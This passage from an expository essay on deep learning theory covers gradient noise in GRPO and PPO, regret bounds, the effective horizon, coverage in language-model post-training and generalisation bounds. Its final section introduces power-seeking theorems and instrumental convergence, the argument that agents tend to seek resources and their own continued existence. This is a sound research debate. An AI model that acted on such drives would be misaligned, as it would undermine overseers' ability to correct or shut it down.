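$$\text{average cosine with the true gradient}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

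where *c* is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data and ν measures its noise. On a simulated running robot with attempts of 200 steps, ν was about 4,032 for GRPO. A batch of 64 attempts then gives only an eighth of the best possible cosine. With attempts of 5 steps, ν was 144 and the same batch gives about 55%. The researchers measured *c* and ν on very large batches and used them to predict the cosine on smaller ones, with a typical error of 0.003 for this robot.

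The formula also suggests that a critic should help most with small batches, where noise matters most. A critic reduces noise, but its errors can bias the gradient, and more data doesn't remove that bias. The results with language models roughly matched this prediction. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with the smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048. Versions of PPO that bootstrapped heavily were the most likely to trail GRPO with large batches. Less bootstrapping had also helped on Atari, although the problem there was exploding values rather than a biased gradient.

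These results are encouraging for simple theory, but the evidence from language models is indirect. Wei and colleagues measured gradients only in the robot and pendulum tasks, and they ran each command-line setting only once. They also note that language-model training uses partly outdated data and an optimiser that changes the direction of each step, which both weaken the link between the formula and the final score.

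## Do worst-case bounds predict where deep reinforcement learning succeeds?

Regret bounds limit how much reward a program loses while it learns, and for tables theorists have come close to the best possible one. Their usual setting is a problem with *S* states and *A* actions, which the program plays in episodes of *H* steps, earning between 0 and 1 per step. After *T* steps in total, the best algorithms have lost at most about

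$$\sqrt{HSAT}$$

compared with an optimal policy. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee less, because every algorithm loses about this much on some problem of the same size.

Suppose *H* = 10, *S* = 1,000 and *A* = 10. After 10 million steps the formula gives a loss of 1 million, or 0.1 per step. After a billion steps it gives 10 million, or 0.01 per step. A hundred times as much experience therefore cuts the average loss by a factor of ten.

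### Optimism about rarely tried actions

Algorithms reach this rate through optimism, which means adding a bonus to the estimated value of any action they have rarely tried. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Constants are Critical in Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard example, a 2017 algorithm called UCBVI. Before each episode, the program estimates the transition probabilities from what it has seen so far. It then runs value iteration backwards from the last step of the episode, adds a bonus to each entry, and plays the actions with the highest totals. In the simplest version, an action that the program has tried *N* times in a given state gets the bonus

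$$b=\frac{2HL}{\sqrt{N}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{5HSAT}{\delta}$$

where δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.

This bonus is large enough that the program almost certainly never underestimates an action's value. In the problem with states A and B, an optimistic program wouldn't settle in A while B might still be excellent. If B turned out to be poor, the program would lose some reward, but the bonus would shrink with each visit.

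The regret bound comes from adding up the bonuses, because the program can lose only about as much as it overestimated. The sum of 1/√*N* over the first *n* tries of an action is about 2√*n*. In the worst case, the program spreads its *T* steps evenly over all *SA* state-action pairs, and the sum is about 2√(*SAT*). Multiplying by 2*HL* gives a regret of order *H*√(*SAT*). Using a bonus that is smaller when the likely next states have similar values replaces *H* with √*H*, giving √(*HSAT*).

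### How long before the bound applies?

The bound proved for the refined bonus has an extra term of order *H*²*S*²*A*, which is smaller than √(*HSAT*) only when *T* is at least about *H*³*S*³*A*. In the example, that means 10³ × 10⁹ × 10 = 10<sup>13</sup> steps, whereas the Atari network trained on 10 million frames. At 10,000 steps per second, 10<sup>13</sup> steps would take about 32 years.

Even this figure leaves out the constants. Drago and colleagues tightened them and still ended up with

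$$24eL\sqrt{HSAT}+616eH^2S^2AL^2+4eH\sqrt{TL}$$

With a 5% chance of failure and 10<sup>13</sup> steps, the first term is about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> and the second about 3.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The program can't lose more than 1 per step, or 10<sup>13</sup> in total, so the bound is vacuous, and it stays vacuous until about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps.

MVP, an algorithm published in 2024, achieves the √(*HSAT*) rate without the condition on *T*, but it is less intuitive and discards samples it has already collected. In the theory, discarding them affects only the constant factor.

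### Is tabular learning a closed problem?

Theorists usually call a problem closed when the best guarantee matches the lower bound up to constant and perhaps logarithmic factors. MVP meets that standard for the tabular problem, but Drago and colleagues disagree that the problem is closed, because the constants can determine how well an algorithm works.

The researchers first tested the algorithms on random problems with three states and three actions. MVP's losses grew without slowing over 100,000 episodes, and began to slow only in runs of a million. UCBVI with the refined bonus did far better. The same happened on RiverSwim, a five-state test of exploration in which a swimmer has to keep going against the current. Shrinking the main part of UCBVI's refined bonus by a factor of √2 cut the algorithm's actual regret by a factor of 1.87, but improved the proved bound by a factor of only 1.25.

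The rate at which worst-case regret grows seems settled. But the algorithm with the stronger worst-case guarantee lost more reward on problems with only a few states, so the rate is a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. Drago and colleagues expect constants to matter even more in deep reinforcement learning, though all their experiments are tabular. They also acknowledge that MVP's proof may contribute techniques useful elsewhere.

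Another weakness of √(*HSAT*) is that the hardest problem of a given size determines it, and better constants wouldn't change that. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved bounds that also depend on how much reward each wrong action loses. They show that, for a fixed problem, the regret of an optimistic algorithm grows only as the logarithm of *T*. Between a million steps and a trillion, √*T* grows a thousandfold but log *T* only doubles.

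They also found a case where optimistic algorithms explore too much. In one state, a wrong action reduces the expected return by only a small amount ε, while wrong actions elsewhere reduce it by at least ½. Adding up the reciprocals of these reductions suggests a regret of about *S* + 1/ε, where *S* is the number of states, but the optimistic algorithms then known have a regret of about *S*/ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, that is a regret of a million instead of about 10,100.

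### Testing the bounds on 155 problems

Popular deep learning algorithms such as PPO and DQN (the algorithm behind DeepMind's Atari player) don't normally use these bonuses. They explore by acting partly at random, which is very inefficient in the worst case. If only one sequence of *H* actions earns a reward, a program may have to try about half of the *A*<sup>*H*</sup> possible sequences. Yet these algorithms often succeed. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether any existing bound could predict when they do.

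Before the BRIDGE data set, nobody could calculate most of the bounds for ordinary benchmarks, because the number of states in them was unknown. To build BRIDGE, the researchers wrote a program that listed every state, reward and transition for 155 deterministic problems. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 from the simple grid worlds of MiniGrid. The largest tables have tens of millions of states. The researchers cut some episodes short to keep the tables manageable, and episodes last between 10 and 200 steps.

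The researchers then ran PPO and DQN on each problem for 5 million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems and DQN in 117. For these problems, they compared the number of steps the algorithm needed with the number each bound gave. A rank correlation of 1 between the two means the bound puts the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty, and 0 means its order is no better than chance.

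| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Correct forecasts of PPO's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| Random play until everything is tried | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million times | 72% |
| Optimism | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times | 67% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times | 86% |
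| The other algorithm's result | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 times | 85% |

The last column gives the share of problems that the best cut-off on each measure correctly classifies as PPO successes or failures. PPO solved 61% of the problems, so always predicting success would be almost as accurate as using the worst-case bound.

The optimism bound is *S* × *A* × *H*, which allows one episode for trying each action in each state. It gives roughly the right number of steps but hardly helps to rank the problems. This is unsurprising, because PPO and DQN don't systematically try every action in every state. This version of the bound is for deterministic problems, so its failure to rank them well doesn't directly test the √(*HSAT*) bound.

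The planning window is the number of steps ahead a program must consider to choose the right action if it ignores all later rewards. It ranks problems fairly well by how long they take to solve, but it greatly overestimates the time itself.

### Learning from random play

Laidlaw and colleagues found a better predictor. They calculated each action's value assuming that the program would act completely at random afterwards. In 104 of the 155 problems, always choosing the action with the highest such value is optimal. PPO solved 80 of these 104 problems (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

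The two-state problem has this property. A program that chooses randomly in A soon ends up in B anyway, so staying in A is worth about 16.5 and moving to B is worth 18. The value for staying is below the correct value of 17.2, but moving is still correctly ranked as the better action.

The property fails if good play requires avoiding mistakes later on. Suppose B has a second button that gives no reward and ends the game. Random play in B is then worth only about 1.8, because the program soon presses it. Moving to B looks worth 1.6 and staying in A looks worth 3.2, so the program stays, although moving and then avoiding the second button is still worth 18. Value iteration can correct this. Starting from the random policy's values, staying still looks better after one sweep, by 3.8 to 3.3, but moving looks better after a second, by 4.7 to 4.5.

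### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), uses this property without knowing the transition probabilities. At the first step of the episode, it tries every sequence of *k* actions *m* times, following each with random play. It adopts the first action of the sequence with the best average reward, then repeats the process for each later step. With *k* = 1, it relies on random play alone. Larger values of *k* replace the extra sweeps.

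There are *H* decisions, *A*<sup>*k*</sup> sequences for each and *m* trials of each sequence, and every trial takes *H* steps. The total is

$$H^2A^k m=H^2A^{h},\qquad h=k+\log_A m$$

The effective horizon is the smallest *h* for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. If a problem has 3 actions and 50 steps, and GORP succeeds with *k* = 1 and *m* = 81, then *h* = 1 + log₃ 81 = 5. GORP needs 50² × 3⁵, or about 600,000 steps, whereas the worst-case bound is about 10<sup>25</sup> steps.

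A lock that opens only for one sequence of actions has an effective horizon about as long as the episode, because random play almost never opens it. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short. It stays short even if all the points arrive at the end, because the random play also continues to the end. In that case, though, the planning window covers the whole episode.

Random play can give a weak but useful signal about which action is best, as it does in Atari's Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. In one position ten steps into the game, going up is worth 0.136 points under random play, waiting 0.118 and going down 0.116. The true values are 5, 4 and 4. Random play scores almost nothing, but going up still has the highest value, though detecting a difference of 0.018 takes many trials. The researchers calculated that the effective horizon for the first 50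 steps is at most 10.2. This gives an upper bound of about 180 million steps to learn the game, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even this bound can be very pessimistic.

Overall, though, the effective horizon predicted the relative difficulty of problems for PPO slightly better than DQN's results did. This is strong evidence that existing bounds left out something important about these benchmarks. It's weaker evidence that the new measure will work elsewhere, because the researchers tested it on the same 155 problems where they had noticed the pattern. The correlations also exclude problems that the algorithm failed to solve.

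Two further experiments are less open to this objection. In the first, the researchers made 77 versions of the MiniGrid problems with extra rewards, chosen so that the best policy stayed the same. The change in training time predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation with the actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. In the second, they started PPO from policies that had already learned from human play or similar problems. The effective horizon predicted the resulting change with a correlation of 0.57, whereas the optimism and planning-window bounds don't depend on the starting policy and so predict no change.

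The effective horizon explains results better than it predicts them, because calculating it requires the full table. It also does not account for generalisation. GORP memorises one sequence of actions, which works only because a deterministic game responds the same way every time.

### When the game is random

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tackled both limitations in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They changed the 155 problems so that, at each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the chosen one. In more than half of the altered problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible reward.

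In a random game, a program may never see the same state twice, so it can't average repeated trials from one position. The follow-up's algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the reward from random play, then applies up to four steps of value iteration to the network's estimates. The proof that it works assumes that the network predicts accurately in new situations drawn from the same source as its training data, which networks often do in practice. SQIRL also collects its data by random play before each round of fitting, so the network's errors don't affect the data it learns from next, as they usually would.

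PPO solved 96 of the altered problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Its training times correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while PPO's and DQN's correlated at 0.48 with each other. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two.

These figures compare one algorithm with another, so they don't show that SQIRL's proved bound is accurate. The researchers also searched for the best *k* and *m* on each problem, but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. Still, SQIRL's results show that random exploration and a few steps of lookahead are enough to solve many of these problems with a neural network. A theory of deep reinforcement learning may therefore not need to explain exploration in the hardest possible problems.

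### Starting from a language model

Random play would be hopeless for a language model because a random string of tokens almost never answers a question. Reinforcement learning instead starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text. Theorists therefore replace the number of states with coverage, which measures how much probability the starting model assigns to good answers.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio of the target policy's probability of an answer to the starting model's. If the target policy nearly always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in a million tries, the coefficient is about a million. They prove that a learner which explores cleverly can succeed with few checked answers even when coverage is poor. But unless the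 target policy has to stay close to the starting model, the learner still needs more computation as coverage worsens, because the number of answers it must generate grows with the coefficient.

Coverage can also get worse during training while a language model's average error in predicting the next token, the usual measure of its quality, keeps falling. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this sometimes happened when they trained models on a reasoning task about graphs. Coverage predicted better than average error whether a model would find a correct answer in a large number of attempts.

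Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, connect coverage directly to the cost of training. They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns, each question has one correct answer, and a margin γ separates each correct token from the alternatives. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, a version of policy gradient can reduce the error to ε with about

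$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks, ignoring logarithms. If α falls from 1% to one in a million, the first term in the brackets rises from 100 to a million.

The difficulty is with questions for which α is close to zero. Suppose the starting model has a reasonable chance of answering correctly on 95% of questions and almost none on the rest. Training can then bring the error down to about 5% with relatively few checks, but going much lower may take about *v*<sup>*n*</sup> checks, where *v* is the number of possible tokens and *n* is the length of the answer. One of the paper's experiments uses 32 possible tokens and 128-token answers, which makes *v*<sup>*n*</sup> about 10<sup>193</sup>.

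Checking each token as the model writes it reduces the search to at most about 32 guesses per token, or 4,096 for the whole answer. In the experiment, the model's initial probability of answering correctly was below 10<sup>−12</sup> for four of the 32 types of question. Training made progress on these four when it checked every token, but not when it checked only complete answers.

The lower bound is a worst-case result, so it shows that some problems need this many checks, but not that mathematics questions do. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, a version with further training in reasoning. The trained model did better overall, but on some questions neither model gave a correct answer in any of its 64 samples. This fits the theory, but 64 samples can't establish that the chance of success is negligible,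 since a model with a 1% chance would fail all 64 times about half the time.

In a more controlled test, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), models were rewarded for producing a particular film quotation after ordinary training had made it more or less likely. Models that already produced the quotation often learned to do so quickly, while those that almost never produced it learned nothing. Among unaltered models, one that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time improved after a plateau of 40 training steps, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% failed to improve.

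That last failure doesn't show an exponential barrier. A 0.5% chance means about one success in every 200 attempts. If the number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/α, the smaller model should have needed about seven times as many as the other, so it might have succeeded in a longer run. The models that almost never produced the quotation are better evidence for the theory, because more attempts would hardly have helped them.

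Clay and colleagues also report that models can learn such unlikely behaviour if the reward gives partial credit. For the quotation, they scored each answer by how few single-character changes it needed to be correct. For a competition mathematics problem, they had another language model award credit for each of five steps in the solution. They note that rewards for intermediate steps have had mixed results in earlier work, and that they could make theirs accurate because they used only one problem.

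## Do generalisation bounds account for deep networks?

Worst-case bounds poorly predicted which games PPO could solve. Supervised learning also has worst-case bounds, called generalisation bounds, and the main tool for proving them is uniform convergence. A uniform convergence bound limits, with high probability, the gap between training error and error on new data for every function in a class at once, so it covers whichever one training produces.

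### The cost of covering every function

Suppose someone fixes a classifier in advance and then checks it on 50,000 examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most 0.55 percentage points above its rate on those examples. Training breaks this reasoning because it chooses the classifier after looking at the examples, and among many candidates a few will do well by luck. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the candidates. With a million of them, the margin grows to 1.3 points. For *N* candidates, *n* examples and a chance of failure δ, the gap is at most

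$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with continuous weights has infinitely many candidates, so theorists replace ln *N* with some other measure of the size of the class. The best known is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of examples that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The number of weights is a rough stand-in for *d*. For a network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images, the bound is √32, or about 5.7, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 160 million images.

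A bound this loose doesn't prove the approach is wrong. Perhaps the functions a network can reach in practice form a much smaller class, and theorists only had to find the right way to measure it.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that hope much harder to hold. (One of them was Ben Recht, who later joined Rahimi in the quarrel over alchemy.) They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results without regularisation:

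| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Random labels have no relationship to the images, so test accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing. But the networks still memorised the training set, taking only a little longer than they did with the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

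Any bound that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples has the same value in both experiments. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points between training and test error, so a valid bound must be at least 0.9. However it is derived, the bound must therefore also be at least 0.9 for the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points.

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can fit random labels, both fail for this reason. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can depend on a single example, but it also ignores the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point in reverse, arguing that if the class of reachable functions were simple, random labels would have produced a high training error.

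Zhang and colleagues tested the usual reply, that regularisation keeps large networks simple, by switching regularisation off. On CIFAR-10, removing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points, but it was still 59.8%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation either. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off units at random during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

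The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the function a network has learned. Hoogland's complaint that the usual measures evaluate the whole set of functions doesn't apply to these bounds.

### Bounds that grow with the data

The size of a network's weights was an obvious measure of its complexity. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, traces the idea to the 1990s, when theorists pointed out that networks with the same architecture, and so the same VC dimension, can generalise differently if their weights differ in size. But he also writes that very little is understood about the right way to measure complexity.

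Zhang and colleagues had already found that weights with a smaller norm (overall size) don't always give a lower test error. They used a kernel method to classify handwritten digits, choosing the smallest weights that classified every training example correctly. The weights had a norm of about 220, and the test error was 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%.

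Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such measures change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until each network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. They then calculated two published bounds from the trained weights. Both depend on how far the weights have moved from their starting values and on how much each layer can stretch its input. Both bounds also contain a factor of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, which should make them shrink with more data.

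Test error fell roughly as *n*<sup>−0.43</sup>, but the bounds rose at least as fast as *n*<sup>0.68</sup>, because with more data the weights moved further from their starting values and the layers stretched their inputs more. At these rates, 16 times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The crude bound based on the number of weights does fall as data is added.

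This happened when the networks updated their weights after every example. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. They might therefore work under a different training recipe, but they would still not explain why the networks generalised under the original one.

### Keeping only the functions that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem. To test this in the case most favourable to uniform convergence, they discarded every function that training never produces and applied the technique only to the rest.

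Their main example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the sum. A few of the input numbers carry a signal that always agrees with the label. The others are noise, and they far outnumber the training examples, with say a million noise numbers and 1,000 examples.

The weights start at zero, and training adds each example to them, multiplied by its label. The signal is the same every time, so it builds up. But the weights also contain the sum of all the noise in the training set. If *z* is the noise in an example with label *y*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the noise and label of training example *i*, then the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label is

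$$4+y\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(z_i\cdot z)$$

The prediction is correct when this number is positive. The 4 comes from the signal. In a million dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so for a new example the 1,000 products add up to about ±1. For a training example, one of the products is the noise vector multiplied by itself, which is about 32 in this construction.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
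|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets only about one new example in 25,000 wrong. But reversing the sign of all the noise in its training set produces a set on which it gets every example wrong.

Uniform convergence fails because of this mirror-image data set. A bound that holds with 75% probability may leave out up to a quarter of all possible data sets, but it must hold for every classifier trained on one of the remaining data sets and tested on any of them. Since the noise is symmetric, each data set is as likely as its mirror image. At most a quarter of data sets are left out, so at most another quarter have a mirror image that is left out. At least half the time, both remain, and the bound must cover a classifier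 with a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on the mirror image, so it can't be below about 0.9999.

The bound is vacuous even though every function left in the class is an excellent classifier, because uniform convergence requires each function to do well even on a data set constructed to make it fail. Generalisation only requires a function to do well on fresh data, which will almost never be the mirror image of a training set.

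Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of the moved points wrong. The boundary between the classes mostly ran between the spheres, except near each training point, where it bulged past the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but complicated close to the training data.

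### How far the result reaches

That conjecture goes well beyond the proof, which covers an artificial data set. The spheres example also uses artificial data. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

The theorem also wouldn't apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how much worse a classifier does on new data than on a sample. Users worry only about that direction, whereas the mirror image is a case in which the classifier does much worse on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter answer that existing techniques don't really produce one-sided bounds. According to their proof, even PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a function chosen at random from similar ones and usually look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in the example.

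One could also delete the noise weights. The remaining classifier has only a few weights and a good bound, and it makes almost the same predictions on new data. But the theorem rules out extending its uniform convergence bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that researchers who had obtained good bounds for compressed networks may have unknowingly removed this kind of memorised noise.

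### A bound from the size of a file

Compression bounds start from the earlier formula for *N* candidates. Dividing the chance of failure equally among them is only one option. A theorist can also give simpler functions a larger share, as long as she fixes the shares before seeing the data. If each extra bit in a function's description roughly halves its share, as in AIXI's weighting of programs, then a function that takes *C* bits to describe satisfies

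$$\text{true error}\;\leq\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this bound is easy to calculate. One trains a network by any method, measures its training error, saves the network as a compressed file and puts the file's size into the formula. The number of functions that the network could compute no longer affects the bound.

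The formula also gives different values for true and random labels. Fifty thousand random labels with ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and almost no such set has a shorter description. A network that reproduces all of them therefore can't be compressed below that size. This makes the square root at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that fits the true labels just as well but compresses to 4,000 bits would get 0.17. Wilson points out that the bound is therefore the kind of measure that Zhang and colleagues themselves asked for in 2021, one that distinguishes natural data from randomised data.

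The more a network can be compressed, the tighter its bound. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network takes up 53 million bits, which gives a bound of 19. Wilson cites work from 2022 that proved, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. By the formula above, a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 500 bytes to match that figure, although PAC-Bayes versions of the bound can reach it with less compression.

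### Compressing language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended the method to models that predict the next token. The error of these models is usually measured in bits of surprise per token. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 1,024 has an error of 10 bits on that token. The formula requires an upper limit on the error, but this measure has none, so the researchers mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions to keep every probability above a fixed minimum. They also treated each document as a single example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another.

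Compressing the model into a small file was harder. The researchers started GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from random values and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed formula turned into changes to the weights. The file then had to contain only that list and the random seed. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

| GPT-2 with 124 million weights | Proved upper bound | Error on held-out text |
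|---|---|---|
| Trained in compressed form | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits |
| Trained normally | 70.76 bits | 4.35 bits |

The compressed model has a meaningful guarantee but performs poorly. Its error of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing at random among about 1,500 tokens, compared with about 20 for the original model, and it often generates ungrammatical text. The bound on its top-choice error rate is 96.4%, compared with an error rate of 99.99% for random guessing. Wilson defends such bounds by saying that compressed networks often do nearly as well as the originals, but this one does not, and the original's bound is still vacuous.

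A second paper by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, deals with most of this problem by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens aren't independent, but the proof uses only the difference between each token's surprise and its expected surprise given the preceding text. These differences still average out over a long sequence.

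Since a data set has many more tokens than documents, the model needs much less compression. The researchers could use public versions of LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, that other people had trained normally and then rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, the model takes up about 140 billion bits, so with a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the formula is about 0.2. If the error on a token can vary by 18 bits, the penalty for complexity is about 3.6 bits, whereas random guessing with this model's vocabulary gives an error of about 15 bits. According to Lotfi and colleagues, these were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models that people use in practice and that write good text.

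The guarantee covers only contexts from the data set, with the next token newly sampled. If the data contain "The meeting will take place on Monday", the bound covers how well the model would predict other plausible endings, such as "Tuesday", but not how well it would handle a new opening. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still measures generalisation because many contexts have several likely continuations. Their estimate of the bounded quantity had a correlation of about 98% with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is weak support, because almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy across a few models from one family.

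Compressing a model further also weakened its recall of memorised facts faster than its ability to recognise patterns. This agrees with the idea behind the bound, since a pattern takes fewer bits to store than a list of unrelated facts.

### Whether a true bound is an explanation

A bound can be true and tight without explaining why a network generalises. For example, the small Inception network misclassified 10.95% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If nobody used those images to tune it, its true error rate is below 12.2% with 95% confidence. This bound is tighter than 16.6% and takes one line of arithmetic.

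Compression bounds are looser but partly explain why deep networks generalise. They show that fitting the data with a short description is enough for generalisation, and a memorising network has no such description. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He blames the confusion on the belief that a learner must restrict itself to a small class of functions, when it can use a huge class and prefer the simpler ones.

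He illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that doubles with each higher power of *x*. If the data follow a simple curve, the polynomial mostly uses the low powers and predicts well between the data points. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise perfectly. Like the networks in the random-label experiment, it can therefore memorise noise and still generalise from structured data. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, behave the same way on CIFAR-10 when some of the labels are wrong.

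The polynomial example is convincing evidence that neural networks are not the only models that behave this way. It explains the networks less completely, because someone wrote the preference for low powers into the polynomial by hand, whereas nobody wrote a preference for short descriptions into a network. We still need to explain why training finds compressible functions at all.

Wilson suggests that compressible solutions take up most of the space of good solutions. In a flat region of the error surface, the weights can change without raising the error much, so a file can store them less precisely. He argues that such regions make up a growing share of all the good solutions as a network gets larger. He cites experimenters who drew weights at random, without gradient descent, until they found a low training error, and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. If that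 holds for larger networks, the architecture explains generalisation more than the training method does. But he says it is an open question why larger models compress better.

The evidence from language models on that point is also mixed. Lotfi and colleagues report in the 2023 paper that larger models have better bounds, and the bound improved from 12.12 bits with 124 million weights to 12.01 with 849 million. But over the same range, the bound on how often the model's top choice is wrong rose from 96.41% to 96.51%. The smallest model was tuned much more, so the larger ones may have had more room to improve.

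Nagarajan and Kolter list their requirements for a bound that explains generalisation. It should be small, apply to the network as actually trained, and depend on width and depth as the real error does. It should also rise as more of the labels become random and fall with more data at the same rate as the real gap. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met all these requirements. The bounds for LLaMA2 come closer, because they are non-vacuous and apply to a normally trained model after rounding. The hardest requirement to meet is the rate at which the bound falls, since the model's compressed size may grow with the amount of data. Wilson reports progress on this in 2025 work by Marc Finzi and others, whose bounds for models with billions of weights describe the Chinchilla scaling laws for language models.

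Even a bound that met every requirement would have limited practical use if it depended on the size of the finished file, because an engineer could calculate it only after training the network. By then, she could test the network on new examples instead. Predicting in advance that a network will generalise requires a theory of which functions training tends to find, which is closer to what Simon and colleagues want from average-case predictions.

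## Do theorems about optimal policies describe trained agents?

Theorems about optimal policies describe the best way to pursue a given goal, but not which goal a trained system will have. That depends on training, just as whether a network generalises depends on which functions training tends to find. The best-known examples are the power-seeking theorems, which concern how many goals are best pursued by keeping one's options open.

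The idea behind the theorems is older. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents with very different goals would want some of the same things, such as resources and continued existence, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Sceptics thought its proponents were attributing human instincts to machines. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a proof that assumes no instincts.

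### Candy now or a choice later

Turner introduced the theorems with a small example. A program can take candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. It keeps its choice forever and collects the same reward for it at every step.

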